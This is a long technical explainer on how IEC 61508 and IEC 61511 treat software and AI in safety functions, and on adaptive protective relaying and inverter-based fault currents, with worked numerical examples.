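A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks about once in 200 years, and technicians test it once a year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is stuck for 0.5/200, or 0.25 percent, of the time. That is also its probability of failing on demand, which falls in the SIL 2 range. Testing twice a year would halve that probability.

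A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specifying, designing, installing or operating the equipment, and it happens every time the conditions that expose the mistake occur. Suppose a programmer stores the pressure in a variable that returns to zero at 100 bar, so the controller reads 101 bar as 1 bar. If technicians test the function at 85 bar, it will pass every time. Every controller running that program, including the backup, will fail above 100 bar.

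Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Incorrect relay settings, which caused about a quarter of North American misoperations in 2024, are systematic failures too.

Engineers can use records of thousands of valves to estimate how often valves stick, but they have no such records for a mistake that nobody has found. IEC 61508 therefore requires engineers to calculate a failure probability for hardware, but to assess software mainly by how its developers worked. Lundteigen describes the aim as keeping the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL target.

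Nobody can calculate how much a given technique reduces the probability of failure, which is the weakness of this approach. A draft of the first edition of Part 3 (IEC, 1997) states that choosing techniques from its tables does not guarantee the required integrity. A SIL 3 certificate for software means that an assessor accepted the developers' work as meeting the SIL 3 rules, not that anyone measured a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands.

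Statistics do matter for existing software. If it wasn't developed to IEC 61508, the developer can try to show that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), requires auditable records of how many copies are running, a history of reported faults, and past use similar to the intended use. Sales of untraceable licences don't count, because they aren't evidence that anyone runs the software. The older edition of Part 7 in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) gives 690,000 runs without a safety-related failure as the number needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 at 99.9 percent confidence, which agrees with the formula for failure-free demands.

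### How the tables of techniques work

Annex A of Part 3 has a table for each stage of development, and each table grades techniques for SIL 1 to SIL 4. The IEC's 1997 draft defines the grades as follows:

- **HR (highly recommended):** developers who do not use the technique should explain why and agree this with the assessor.
- **R (recommended):** the same kind of advice, but weaker.
- **--- (no recommendation):** the table gives no advice for or against the technique.
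- **NR (not recommended):** developers who use the technique should explain why in their safety planning.

In that draft, for example, formal proof has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at SIL 4. Where the table gives alternatives, marked with letters such as 3a and 3b, the developer needs only one of them.

Two developers can use the same technique with very different thoroughness, so the second edition of Part 3 added an informal scale of rigour. As the 61508 Association explains, black-box testing based on the tester's judgement has the lowest rigour, R1. Testing against an objective criterion, such as the share of code the tests exercise, can reach R2. Systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, such as a formal proof, is R3. The guide asks for at least R1 at SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest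 available rigour at SIL 4.

### The entry on artificial intelligence

Table A.2 covers software architecture. Two of its entries often come up in discussions of AI:

| Entry in Table A.2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence - fault correction | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | --- | NR | NR | NR |

Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, gives these grades for AI in the 2010 edition. Both entries had the same grades in the 1997 draft, long before deep learning became common in engineering.

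Some specialists treat the AI entry as a ban. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, but she also explains that developers who use a technique graded NR should justify it, which is closer to the standard's own definition of the grade. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, describes the same duty to justify NR techniques in the hardware tables of Part 2.

The justification would still be difficult. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) sets out the properties in Table C.2 of Part 3 that AI may make harder to achieve: correctness against the specification, freedom from intrinsic design faults, simplicity and understandability, predictable behaviour, and a design that engineers can verify and test. A developer who wants to use a neural network at SIL 2 would have to show that the network does what the specification requires, although the specification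 shaped it only through the training data. The developer would also have to explain how a reviewer can understand the network's decision rule.

The entry is also narrower than its name suggests. In IEC 61508, a fault is a defect in the equipment or software, not a short circuit on a power line. "Fault correction" means keeping the system working after such a defect. For example, if a pressure sensor fails, a program might estimate the missing reading from temperature and flow so the plant can keep running. A network that detects short circuits from current and voltage does not correct faults in this sense.

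The older edition of Part 7 also defines dynamic reconfiguration narrowly. It means moving software functions to the resources that still work after part of the system fails, such as when one processor takes over another's tasks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that a model which keeps learning is reconfiguring itself, so the same objection applies. The analogy is reasonable, since both change the system after its assessment, but the description of the technique doesn't mention learning. A network with frozen weights also does not reconfigure itself.

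Clause C.3.9 of Part 7 is more favourable to AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband and Schäbe, quotes the clause's claim that AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". Analog Devices' engineer finds hope in this clause, but it justifies the claim on the grounds that the rules could come directly from the specification and be checked against it. The older edition has the same text under a different number, and cites a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 book on expert systems. An expert system applies rules that people can read, such as "if the pressure rises while the inlet valve is closed, suspect the sensor". The clause gives little support to a network whose rule nobody can check against the specification. The older edition also refers readers to the negative grades in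 Table A.2, and warns that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it.

Taken literally, Table A.2 neither approves nor rejects a learned detector that decides when to trip. The developer still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3, which was written for conventional software. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, finds that AI methods differ greatly from the techniques that conventional standards recommend, so developers will need alternative safety arguments. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) goes further and argues that choosing measures by SIL hardly works for machine learning.

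CASS (2023), the assessment template that accompanies the 61508 Association's guide, makes it difficult for a developer to avoid the problem by treating the network's weights as configuration data and certifying only the short program that multiplies and adds them. It requires configuration data to be consistent with the safety requirements and to have a permitted range and authorised combinations of values. An engineer can meet this requirement for a trip threshold, for example by allowing any value from 75 to 83 bar, but nobody knows how to state which combinations of a million weights are safe.

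### The third edition

IEC 61508 is under revision, but Lundteigen's text of July 2026 still treats the 2010 edition as current, so that edition's grades for AI still apply. Myklebust and colleagues called the standard "somewhat outdated" in 2024. Their lifecycle for a learned component includes phases that the existing functional safety standards don't cover, such as monitoring for changes in the input data. The committees are developing separate guidance on AI in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor. A company designing a product now should not assume that the third edition will relax Table A.2, because draft changes have no force until the IEC publishes the new edition.

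### What a plant's engineers may program

Most plant engineers never use the tables in Part 3, because they configure certified products instead of writing software from scratch. IEC 61511 divides programming languages into three classes according to how much the user can change.

| Language class | What the user can change | Rules that apply | Where a pressure threshold would be |
|---|---|---|---|
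| Fixed program | A few parameters, such as a transmitter's range or an alarm level | Choose, check and protect the values, and follow the safety manual | A number entered in a dedicated pressure switch |
| Limited variability | How ready-made functions from a library connect | IEC 61511's process for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing application programs | A constant in a comparison block |
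| Full variability | Anything that a general language such as C can express | The software rules in IEC 61508-3 | A constant in the source code |

CASS warns that full variability takes much more effort and much more rigorous checking than limited variability. Plant engineers therefore have a strong practical reason to use ready-made functions, even if they could write a cleverer program in C.

Manufacturers restrict these languages further. Lundteigen gives the example of ABB's safety controller, which engineers can program with function block diagrams up to SIL 3. They can also write structured text, which looks more like ordinary code, but cannot use loops in it. Flow-chart sequences are allowed only up to SIL 2. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineering software will not load it into the controller.

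These classes describe how much freedom the user has to program a device, not how complex the device is. A manufacturer could sell a detector containing a neural network and let the plant adjust only the alarm level. For the plant, this would be a fixed program device, as simple to configure as a pressure switch. The manufacturer would still have to justify the network under IEC 61508, and the plant's engineers would depend entirely on that justification because they couldn't check the network themselves.

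### Keeping safety functions separate from ordinary control

If the same controller runs both ordinary control and a safety function, one failure could raise the pressure in a process and also prevent the safety shutdown. IEC 61511 therefore requires engineers to keep safety functions separate from ordinary control.

IEC 61508 applies the same principle inside a product. If software performs both safety and non-safety functions, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the parts are adequately independent. If it performs functions with different SILs, all of it must meet the highest SIL unless they can show the same independence. Suppose ten of a controller's 200 software modules carry out a SIL 3 function. Without evidence of independence, all 200 must follow the SIL 3 rules. Assessors following the 61508 Association's guide check that non-safety software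 can't deprive the safety functions of memory, processor time or access to inputs and outputs.

This separation lets a plant run learned software, such as a model that adjusts temperatures to save fuel, in its ordinary control system, provided that the plant's hazard analysis covers what the software could do wrong. The shutdown valve still closes at the same pressure. But if the model can also change the shutdown threshold, it is part of the safety function and has to meet the rules for that function's SIL.

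### One change to a shutdown threshold

Suppose the pressure in a vessel must never exceed 90 bar, and a SIL 2 function closes the feed valve when it reaches 80 bar. During start-up, harmless peaks of 81 bar sometimes trip the plant, so the operators ask for a threshold of 84 bar.

An engineer first writes a modification request. The IEC's 1997 draft requires the request to state the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Nobody may start work until the request is authorised.

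The engineers then carry out an impact analysis. In the worst case, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second. The sensor and controller take one second to respond and the valve takes eight seconds to close, so the pressure can rise another 4.5 bar after it reaches the threshold. The transmitter may also read 1.5 bar too low. With a threshold of 84 bar, the function might not respond until the real pressure is 85.5 bar, and the pressure would then peak at 90 bar, which leaves no margin. With a threshold of 83 bar, the pressure would peak at 89 bar, and a harmless peak of 81 bar would not cause a trip even if the transmitter read 1.5 bar too high. The engineers decide that a 1 bar margin is enough, approve 83 bar and update the safety requirements specification.

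How engineers make the change depends on the language class. In a limited variability program, an engineer alters one constant, and a colleague compares the new program with the old one to confirm that nothing else has changed. The controller may also enforce version control. Rockwell Automation's *SIL Requirements* specifies that, to operate at SIL 2 or SIL 3, the company's controller needs a safety signature, which identifies a particular version of the safety program.

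The amount of repeated checking depends on the SIL. These are the grades in the IEC's 1997 draft:

| Step after a change | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the impact | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Recheck the changed module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Recheck other affected modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Revalidate the complete system | --- | R | HR | HR |

At SIL 2, the engineers would test the comparison block just below and just above 83 bar. They would also recheck anything that uses its result, such as the logic that holds the valve shut until an operator resets it. A full test, from the pressure sensor to the valve, is recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3. The function may be unable to protect the vessel during testing, so the plant needs a temporary substitute, such as an operator who watches a second pressure gauge and can shut off the feed. The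 engineers record the change, the tests and the approvals.

IEC 61508 calls for a more independent assessor at higher SILs. An independent person can assess a SIL 1 function. At SIL 2, the assessor may have to come from a separate department if the design is novel or complex. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends an independent organisation.

This procedure works well for changes that people make occasionally. A program that chose a new threshold every hour would make up to 8,760 changes a year, and nobody could analyse and authorise each of them. Engineers would instead have to approve the program and a range of thresholds in advance, which means treating the program as safety software.

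### The rules for grid relays

Most relays on power lines have no SIL certificate, and grid operators generally don't assign SILs to line protection. Manufacturers base their type tests on product standards such as the IEC 60255 series. In North America, NERC's standards apply to relay owners. These include PRC-027 on coordination, PRC-023 on load, PRC-005 on maintenance, and PRC-004, which requires owners to investigate misoperations and deal with their causes.

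None of these standards grades software techniques by SIL. A utility that wants to use a learned detector on a transmission line therefore doesn't have to justify an exception to Table A.2. It also has no equivalent table listing the checks an assessor would expect, so its engineers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Some relays come under functional safety rules because of where they are used. If a motor relay in a refinery stops a compressor as part of a SIL 2 function, the plant operator has to show that the relay is suitable for that function, even if an identical relay elsewhere on the site only protects a motor from overheating.

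Changing a line relay's setting involves many of the same steps as changing the pressure threshold. The main difference is that an independent assessor has examined how the manufacturer developed a SIL-certified controller's software, whereas for most line relays the utility relies on the manufacturer's own quality control, type tests and years of service.

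## Deciding whether settings may change in service

Engineers choose relay settings from a study of fault currents, but those currents can change when a line goes out for maintenance or a generator stops. Chattopadhyay (1993), in a thesis on adaptive protection for a distribution network, argued that engineers can hardly identify every operating condition in advance, so they choose compromise settings. In some conditions the relays then trip too slowly, disconnect more of the network than necessary, or don't trip at all. Adaptive relaying is meant to avoid that compromise.

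### What the 1988 papers proposed

Two papers in the October 1988 issue of an IEEE journal described adaptive relaying for transmission lines. Horowitz, Phadke and Thorp (1988), in *Adaptive transmission system relaying*, examined how digital relays could follow changes in the grid to reduce the compromises between dependability and security. Rockefeller and colleagues, in *Adaptive transmission relaying concepts for improved performance*, proposed changing a relay's settings or logic when a line or generator goes out of service, because the loss redistributes fault current. They also wanted relays to adapt to the weather and to operating experience.

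Most of the ideas from Rockefeller and colleagues needed computers at three levels. Processors would sit beside the relays, a host computer would run each substation, and central computers would send changes to the substations before or after a disturbance. They recommended starting with the lowest level, using signals available inside the substation.

*Adaptive relaying* (Phadke and Horowitz, 1990) lists several problems that changing relay settings in service might solve. One is cold load pickup. After a long outage, heaters and refrigerators all start at once, and the surge can trip an overcurrent relay that normal load would not. An adaptive relay could raise its threshold for a few minutes. Another is end-of-line protection. The zone in which a distance relay trips without delay normally stops short of the far end of the line. But if the breaker there is open, no current can flow past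 it to a fault on the next line, so the zone could safely cover the whole line.

Transformer protection compares the currents on the two sides of the transformer, and the ratio between them shifts when the transformer changes taps to adjust its voltage. A fixed setting has to tolerate this shift, but a relay that received the tap position could be more sensitive. In automatic reclosing, an adaptive scheme could check for signs that the fault has gone before re-energising the line.

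The amount of information a relay needs to change its settings in service depends greatly on the purpose of the change. For cold load pickup, a relay needs only its own record of how long the current was zero. To extend its immediate zone, it needs the position of one distant breaker. Backup protection may need information on which generators are running elsewhere on the grid.

### A backup relay and a source it cannot measure

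Suppose lines A–B and B–C each have an impedance of 10 ohms. A distance relay at A protects line A–B, and a delayed zone in the same relay backs up the protection on B–C, so it should respond to any fault as far as C. When a fault occurs at C, a power station at B feeds it as much current as flows through the relay at A.

If the current at the relay is I, line A–B carries I and line B–C carries 2I. The voltage at A is the sum of the voltage drops along the two lines:

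V = 10 × I + 10 × 2I = 30 × I

The relay divides V by I and measures 30 ohms. If the power station is out of service, both lines carry the same current and the relay measures 20 ohms. Engineers call the current the station adds infeed. If the infeed is k times the current at the relay, the measured impedance is 10 + 10 × (1 + k) ohms.

With a 10 percent margin, the right reach is 33 ohms when the power station is in service and 22 ohms when it is not. The table assumes that no other source feeds in at C.

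| Reach | Power station at B | How far the zone extends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 ohms | Out | 2 ohms past C | As intended |
| 22 ohms | In | 6 ohms into B–C | No backup from A for the last 4 ohms |
| 33 ohms | In | 1.5 ohms past C | As intended |
| 33 ohms | Out | 13 ohms past C | The zone covers other lines too |

A reach that is too long doesn't cause an immediate false trip, because the delay gives relays closer to the fault time to act. But the engineer has to coordinate that delay with more relays. At the same voltage and angle, a relay with a 33-ohm reach will also trip at two thirds of the load that a 22-ohm reach would allow. The long zones that tripped in the 2003 blackout had this weakness.

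A relay whose reach is too short may still clear the fault eventually. If the power station's own protection disconnects the station, the infeed stops, and the relay at A then measures 20 ohms and starts its delay. The fault therefore lasts for two delays instead of one.

An adaptive scheme would use a reach of 33 ohms while the power station is connected and 22 ohms otherwise, so it needs the position of the power station's breaker. It may also need the number of generators running, because k depends on the strength of the sources at A and B. If half the generators at B stop and k falls to 0.5, the fault at C appears at 25 ohms. The engineer could add a third reach of 27.5 ohms or keep 33 ohms whenever any generator is connected.

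The information can arrive before the fault. *Adaptive Distance Relaying Scheme for the Protection of Teed Circuits* (Teliani, 1991) presents a distance relay for lines with three ends, where infeed causes the same error. The relay needs data on operating conditions at the other ends, but not in real time. A message a few seconds old is good enough as long as no source has changed since.

If the messages stop, the relay should return to 33 ohms, where it behaves exactly like a conventional relay with a fixed long reach. Wrong data, however, can make it worse than the conventional relay. If a faulty contact reports that the power station is out when it is running, the relay changes to 22 ohms, and 40 percent of line B–C loses the backup from A that a fixed 33-ohm setting would have provided.

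Adaptation is therefore hard to justify if a fixed reach of 33 ohms still allows enough load. If it doesn't, the engineer can either adapt the reach or install a second relay at B, which would measure faults on B–C without error from the infeed. The extra relay costs money, but it needs no information from the power station.

### The Californian voting scheme

A more ambitious proposal changes the number of relays that must agree. CIEE's *Advanced Protection Systems Using Wide Area Measurements*, a summary from a Californian energy research institute, describes the aim as adjusting the balance between security and dependability while the grid is running. Virginia Tech led the research from October 2006 to September 2010 with a $609,000 award from the California Energy Commission. The researchers planned to test the proposal on models of California's transmission grid.

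Any one of three relays at an important location can trip the line when the grid is lightly loaded, but two must signal a trip when the grid is stressed. This is meant to keep a hidden failure in one relay from disconnecting the line. The stricter requirement follows from the cost-threshold rule, since a false trip does more harm on a stressed grid.

To tell a stressed grid from a safe one, the scheme uses phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents at distant places against a common clock. They send their readings to a computer called a phasor data concentrator. *Methodology for a Security-Dependability Adaptive Protection Scheme based on Data Mining* (2009), the dissertation that developed the method, classifies the readings with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that an algorithm fits to data. A small tree might check whether one line carries more than 1,200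 A and, if so, whether another carries more than 900 A. If both do, it would classify the grid as stressed.

The classifier is a decision tree learned from data, but an engineer can read a tree of modest size and check each threshold against what is known about the grid. Each of its two outputs selects a complete voting arrangement that engineers can study beforehand. A wrong classification makes the protection too unlikely or too likely to trip, but it doesn't open a breaker by itself.

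*Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees* (2011) built the scheme with a hardware data concentrator and again with a software one. Both versions worked with only a few measurement units. The thesis also measured the delays in the units, the concentrator and the relays, and judged that they would hardly affect the voting scheme. This is plausible, because the classification comes before the fault and the relays still trip from their own measurements. The conclusion is less reassuring once a cascade has begun. In the Iberian blackout, the grid separated from France less than half a minute after the first loss of generation.

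A simpler alternative to the scheme is to require two out of three votes all the time. Suppose one disturbance in ten is a fault on the line, and each relay independently misses 1 percent of faults and trips on 2 percent of harmless disturbances. Letting any one relay trip is then better than permanent voting only if a missed fault is more than about 1,700 times as harmful as a false trip. Below that ratio, the engineer should choose voting whether or not the grid is stressed, and the classifier adds nothing.

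Switching makes more sense if one of the three relays is much more sensitive than the others. The adaptive scheme lets the other two outvote it only when the grid is stressed.

*Application of Advanced Wide Area Early Warning Systems with Adaptive Protection* reports that researchers from three universities and two Californian utilities later developed and field-tested two methods for adaptive protection. One detects stress and sends a signal that changes how the relays respond. The other warns engineers when a power swing that the grid can survive comes close to a relay's tripping zone, so that they can reconsider the setting. The warning is much easier to accept than an automatic change because the relay stays unchanged until an engineer has studied the problem.

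A field test can show that the signals arrive and the relays respond to them, but it is unlikely to show that the scheme prevents blackouts, because that would require a relay with a hidden failure at one of the chosen locations while the grid was already stressed.

A separate project, from October 2008 to October 2011, covered four other uses. According to CIEE's *Adaptive Relaying Technology Development & Measurements*, one was to stop backup zone 3 relays from tripping when distant measurements show that they should not. The researchers chose functions that would work despite the delay in receiving these measurements. They planned to demonstrate three of the tools for California's grid operator and begin handing prototypes to a vendor.

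### What utilities use

Adaptive protection in ordinary use is much simpler. *Adaptive Protective Relay Settings* (Mukherjee, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) describes current methods from the viewpoint of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Relays typically store four to eight settings groups. A distance relay may have one for summer and one for winter, because a line can carry more current in cold weather. Another group, used when crews work on a live line, lowers the threshold for an immediate trip and blocks all reclosing. If a worker causes a fault, the relay trips sooner and doesn't re-energise the line afterwards.

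A calendar or a switch can select a settings group without an estimate of the grid's state. Kazimier and colleagues also describe these groups as readily available, but neither source gives the number of utilities that use them.

Reclosing can likewise be adapted in simple or ambitious ways. Blocking it during live-line work is an established use of a settings group. Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a scheme that would collect and forecast data to decide when to reclose on a microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid.

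Utilities reportedly do not use full self-setting, in which a computer calculates and applies the settings without human help. Protection engineers still run the fault studies, choose the settings and validate them before installation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built a relay that simulates the network and calculates its own settings, but the laboratory's researchers say it needs more work. They suggest using machine learning only to identify which circuits are connected, and ordinary algorithms to calculate the settings.

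One of the simpler methods from Mukherjee and colleagues shows why even a short formula needs careful study. The relay sets its trip threshold by multiplying the present load current by a fixed factor, capped at the equipment's rating. With a factor of 1.5 and a rating of 500 A, a load of 200 A gives a threshold of 300 A. If a fault then draws 450 A, the formula immediately raises the threshold to 500 A and the relay doesn't trip. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore delay the calculation by five minutes, so that the relay compares the fault current with a threshold based on the earlier load.

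The delay creates other problems. If operators transfer customers from a neighbouring circuit and the load jumps from 200 A to 350 A, the threshold is still 300 A and the relay trips a healthy circuit. After an hour's outage, the load five minutes earlier was zero, so the threshold is also zero and the relay trips as soon as power returns. A minimum threshold would solve the second problem, but only if the designer anticipates it.

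### Testing the reasons for caution

Differential protection already needs a channel between the two ends of a line, and engineers use it for their most important lines, so dependence on communications is a weaker objection to adaptive relays than it may seem. An adaptive relay can often tolerate a slower channel, because it receives the information before the fault. The engineer has to decide what the relay does when the channel fails, and should assume that other equipment may fail at the same time. A storm can damage the channel, disconnect a power station and cause a fault within the same minute.

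Stale data is a more serious problem. A time stamp lets the relay reject an old message, but not a new message from a faulty contact. A second measurement can help. If the contact indicates that a power station is disconnected while its line carries 500 A, the scheme should reject the signal and use its default setting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest comparing a fault's calculated and actual locations, since a large difference may mean that the relay's model of the network is wrong, but this check comes too late for the first fault.

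A relay is also disabled while it changes groups, typically for one second. A relay that changed every hour would be disabled for 2.4 hours a year, or 0.03 percent of the time. This is a small risk if changes and faults are unrelated, but an adaptive scheme may change groups because of a fault. In the 2024 data-centre event, a relay that started to change groups at the first trip would still have been disabled half a second later, when automatic controls re-energised the fault. The scheme should therefore wait until reclosing has finished, or leave a second relay in service during the change.

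Mukherjee and colleagues prefer to avoid the gap by programming all the alternatives inside one group. Nothing then has to switch off, and there can be more than eight alternatives. But the utility needs engineers who can program relays, and those engineers have more logic to check.

Limited staffing is an argument both for and against letting settings change in service. Ten relays with four setting groups each need 40 sets of settings instead of ten, which adds work for engineers who already make too many setting errors. But *Rebirth of the Phase Comparison Line Protection Principle* (2006), an article in a relay manufacturer's journal, says that overloaded engineering departments struggle to keep existing settings up to date as the grid changes. A program could do some of that updating.

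The article recommends comparing the currents at the two ends of the line instead. That kind of protection has few or no settings that depend on the rest of the grid, so there is little to adapt. The manufacturer sells such relays, but the argument is sound for a line's main protection. Comparing the currents on A–B doesn't solve the backup problem at A, because it gives no protection for B–C.

Under NERC's standards, the owner has to investigate a misoperation and deal with its cause whether a person or a program chose the setting, so liability is the least convincing reason for treating adaptive settings as a special case. The practical problem is that it is harder to prove afterwards what an adaptive setting was and why. The approved file is enough for a settings group, but for a recalculated setting the owner also needs the program version, the inputs and a record of the value in force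 at the moment of the trip. A utility that can't keep those records shouldn't let the program change the relay's settings.

### Coordinating several relays

Settings that work well together can fail when only one relay's settings have changed. Suppose an upstream relay backs up a downstream one and should wait 0.3 seconds longer before it trips. Both relays have a slow settings group for normal operation and a fast one for maintenance.

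| Upstream relay | Downstream relay | Upstream delay | Downstream delay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| Slow | Fast | 0.7 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Fast | Fast | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Fast | Slow | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | None |

In the last row, both relays trip for a downstream fault and disconnect more customers than necessary. An interlock can prevent this by requiring the downstream relay to change first when the pair moves from slow to fast, and the upstream relay to change first when the pair moves back. If a message is lost halfway, the relays stay in the second row, where backup is slower but the correct relay still trips first.

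The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of relays. Ten relays with four groups each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If one command selects the same group for all of them, only four combinations are intended. The engineer should also study the 120 cases in which one relay fails to follow the command (four intended combinations × ten relays × three wrong groups).

The relays also pass through intermediate combinations as they change one after another. Changing ten relays from one group to another creates nine of these. Four groups form six pairs, so there are 54 intermediate combinations in all if the relays change back in the reverse order. Twelve of them are already among the 120 cases with one relay in the wrong group. The engineer must therefore study 4 + 120 + 54 − 12 = 166 combinations, provided that the interlock works and no more than one relay fails to respond.

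Fewer checks are also needed when each relay interacts with only a few others. If the ten relays protect a chain of lines and each has to coordinate only with the next, there are nine neighbouring pairs. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of setting groups, so 9 × 16 = 144 checks are enough to verify coordination for all 1,048,576 combinations, even without an interlock.

A computer could also try every combination in about 12 days, at one per second, but each combination needs tests with different fault locations and different lines in service. An engineer then has to judge the tests that fail, so interlocks save more engineering time than computing time.

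The calculation for neighbouring pairs holds only until a trip shifts load onto other lines, as happened in 2003. Two relays that never need to coordinate during a single fault can then affect each other. The engineer can use the 144 checks for ordinary coordination but must simulate the whole network to look for cascades.

If relays recalculate their settings in service, the engineer cannot list every combination of settings in advance. Ten relays that could each be set to any reach from 22 to 33 ohms in steps of 0.1 ohm would have 111 possible values each, or about 280 billion billion combinations. The engineer would instead have to show that a general rule holds across the whole range and design the scheme to reject any setting that breaks it. For instance, the rule might require the upstream relay to always wait at least 0.3 seconds longer than the downstream one.

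## Protecting lines fed by inverters

Each settings group depends on a study of the fault currents the relay will measure. That study is fairly easy when the current comes from synchronous generators, the rotating machines in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants. It is much harder near inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants connected through power electronics, because software shapes their current during a fault. This difficulty is one of the main arguments for adaptive protection today.

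### Why relays work well with synchronous generators

During a fault, a synchronous generator's magnetised rotor keeps turning and inducing a voltage in the windings. Only the impedance of the machine and the network limits the current, so a nearby short circuit draws several times the rated current. *Technical Perspectives on Fault Current Injection Requirements in IEEE Std 2800-2022* (Patel, Baker and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a machine with three types of fault and three operating conditions. In every case, the change in voltage divided by the change in reactive current, both as fractions of their rated values, was between 0.147 and 0.149. A fault that removed all the voltage would therefore draw about 1/0.148, or 6.8, times the rated current.

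For solar inverters from three manufacturers, the same ratio ranged from 0.29 to 1.12, depending on the manufacturer, the fault and the operating condition. An inverter's controls limit its current because its semiconductors overheat if they carry much more than their rated current. Kasztenny, Fischer and Hooshyar (2026), in *From Complexity to Consistency*, put this limit at about 1.2 to 1.5 times rated current. It may eventually rise to about 2, but they expect manufacturers to keep sizing inverters for ordinary load because larger semiconductors cost more.

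The timing of the current matters as well as its size. A transmission line carries three alternating currents, normally equal in size and a third of a cycle apart. When a fault upsets this balance, engineers split the currents into three components. The positive-sequence component is the normal balanced set, and the negative-sequence component is a balanced set that peaks in the opposite order across the conductors. The zero-sequence component is the same in all three conductors and returns through the earth.

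A healthy line has almost no negative-sequence current, so relays can use it to detect faults. With synchronous generators, this current leads the negative-sequence voltage by about 90 degrees if the fault is in front of the relay, and lags it by about 90 degrees if the fault is behind. Most inverters on transmission grids are grid-following, meaning they synchronise their output to the voltage they measure. Designers originally made nearly all of these inverters supply only balanced current, and any negative-sequence current the inverters do supply may have almost any angle.

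### How each element goes wrong

Suppose a source rated at 400 A feeds a line whose overcurrent relay picks up at 600 A, or 1.5 times rated current. A synchronous generator that supplies six times its rated current delivers 2,400 A into a fault. On the common IEC standard inverse curve, with a time multiplier of 0.1, the relay trips after half a second. An inverter plant with the same rating supplies 1.2 times its rated current, or 480 A, so the relay never trips.

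The engineer could lower the pickup to 440 A, but the relay would then take 8 seconds to trip at 480 A, and a load slightly above the rating would trip it too. Real plants may supply even less fault current relative to their rating. *Fault Contributions From Inverter-Based Resources* (Nagpal, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) describes about 30 events recorded over 25 years. In one, in February 2024, a fault occurred about a mile from a substation that connects several solar and battery plants. The batteries were rated at 1,200 A in total, and engineers would have expected them to supply up to 1,560 A. They supplied about 860 A, which is less than they can supply to ordinary load, so no current threshold could have distinguished the fault from load.

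Directional elements fail when the angle of the negative-sequence current drifts. In March 2022, an earth fault occurred just outside a very short line to a 30 MW solar plant. The line had a permissive scheme. After 22 ms, the grid-end relay wrongly indicated a fault on the line for half a cycle and sent the solar-end relay permission to trip. The signal arrived at 42 ms. By then the angle had changed and the fault's direction was clear, but the solar-end relay had already detected a fault ahead of it, so it tripped the healthy line. Nagpal and colleagues consider this one of the most common types of relay misoperation near inverters.

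In *Evaluating Protection System Performance for a Real-World Weak Grid Area*, Hasan, Velaga and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drift in a laboratory. They simulated faults on part of Florida Power and Light's grid and fed the results into real relays with the utility's settings. One of the lines is 113 miles long and has a 150 MW solar and battery plant at one end. With the whole grid in service, the negative-sequence current led the voltage by about 99 degrees in each of the first three cycles of a fault between two conductors. When another line was out and the inverters were the only source at their end, the angle was 171 degrees in the first cycle, −138 in the second and −67 in the third.

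The directional element at that end never indicated a fault on the line. Because it supervises the distance elements and the fault current was low, those elements missed all six simulated faults involving two conductors. The relay did detect faults from one conductor to earth, after 1.5 to 4.9 cycles (25 to 81 ms), by switching to zero-sequence measurements. Zero-sequence current flows through the plant's earthed transformer, so it doesn't depend on the inverter's software.

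Distance elements can also trip when they should not. In another event in March 2022, a fault occurred on a 78-mile line from a group of wind plants, about half a mile from the grid end. The immediate zone of the wind plants' relay covered 85 percent of the line, but it tripped for this fault, which was at more than 99 percent of the line's impedance. The grid lost 400 MW of generation. The measured impedance was oscillating, and the voltage had shifted away from the pre-fault voltage that the relay used as a reference.

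Resistance at the fault causes a further error. Suppose a fault has a resistance of 5 ohms, and the grid supplies 5,000 A to it from the far end. If a synchronous generator at the near end supplies 2,500 A in phase with the grid's current, the voltage across the fault is 5 × 7,500 = 37,500 V. The generator's relay divides this voltage by 2,500 A, which adds 15 ohms to its estimate of the line's impedance. If an inverter supplies only 500 A instead, the error is 55 ohms. If the two currents are also 60 degrees out of phase, part of the error is a reactance of 43 ohms, which can make the fault appear farther away or nearer.

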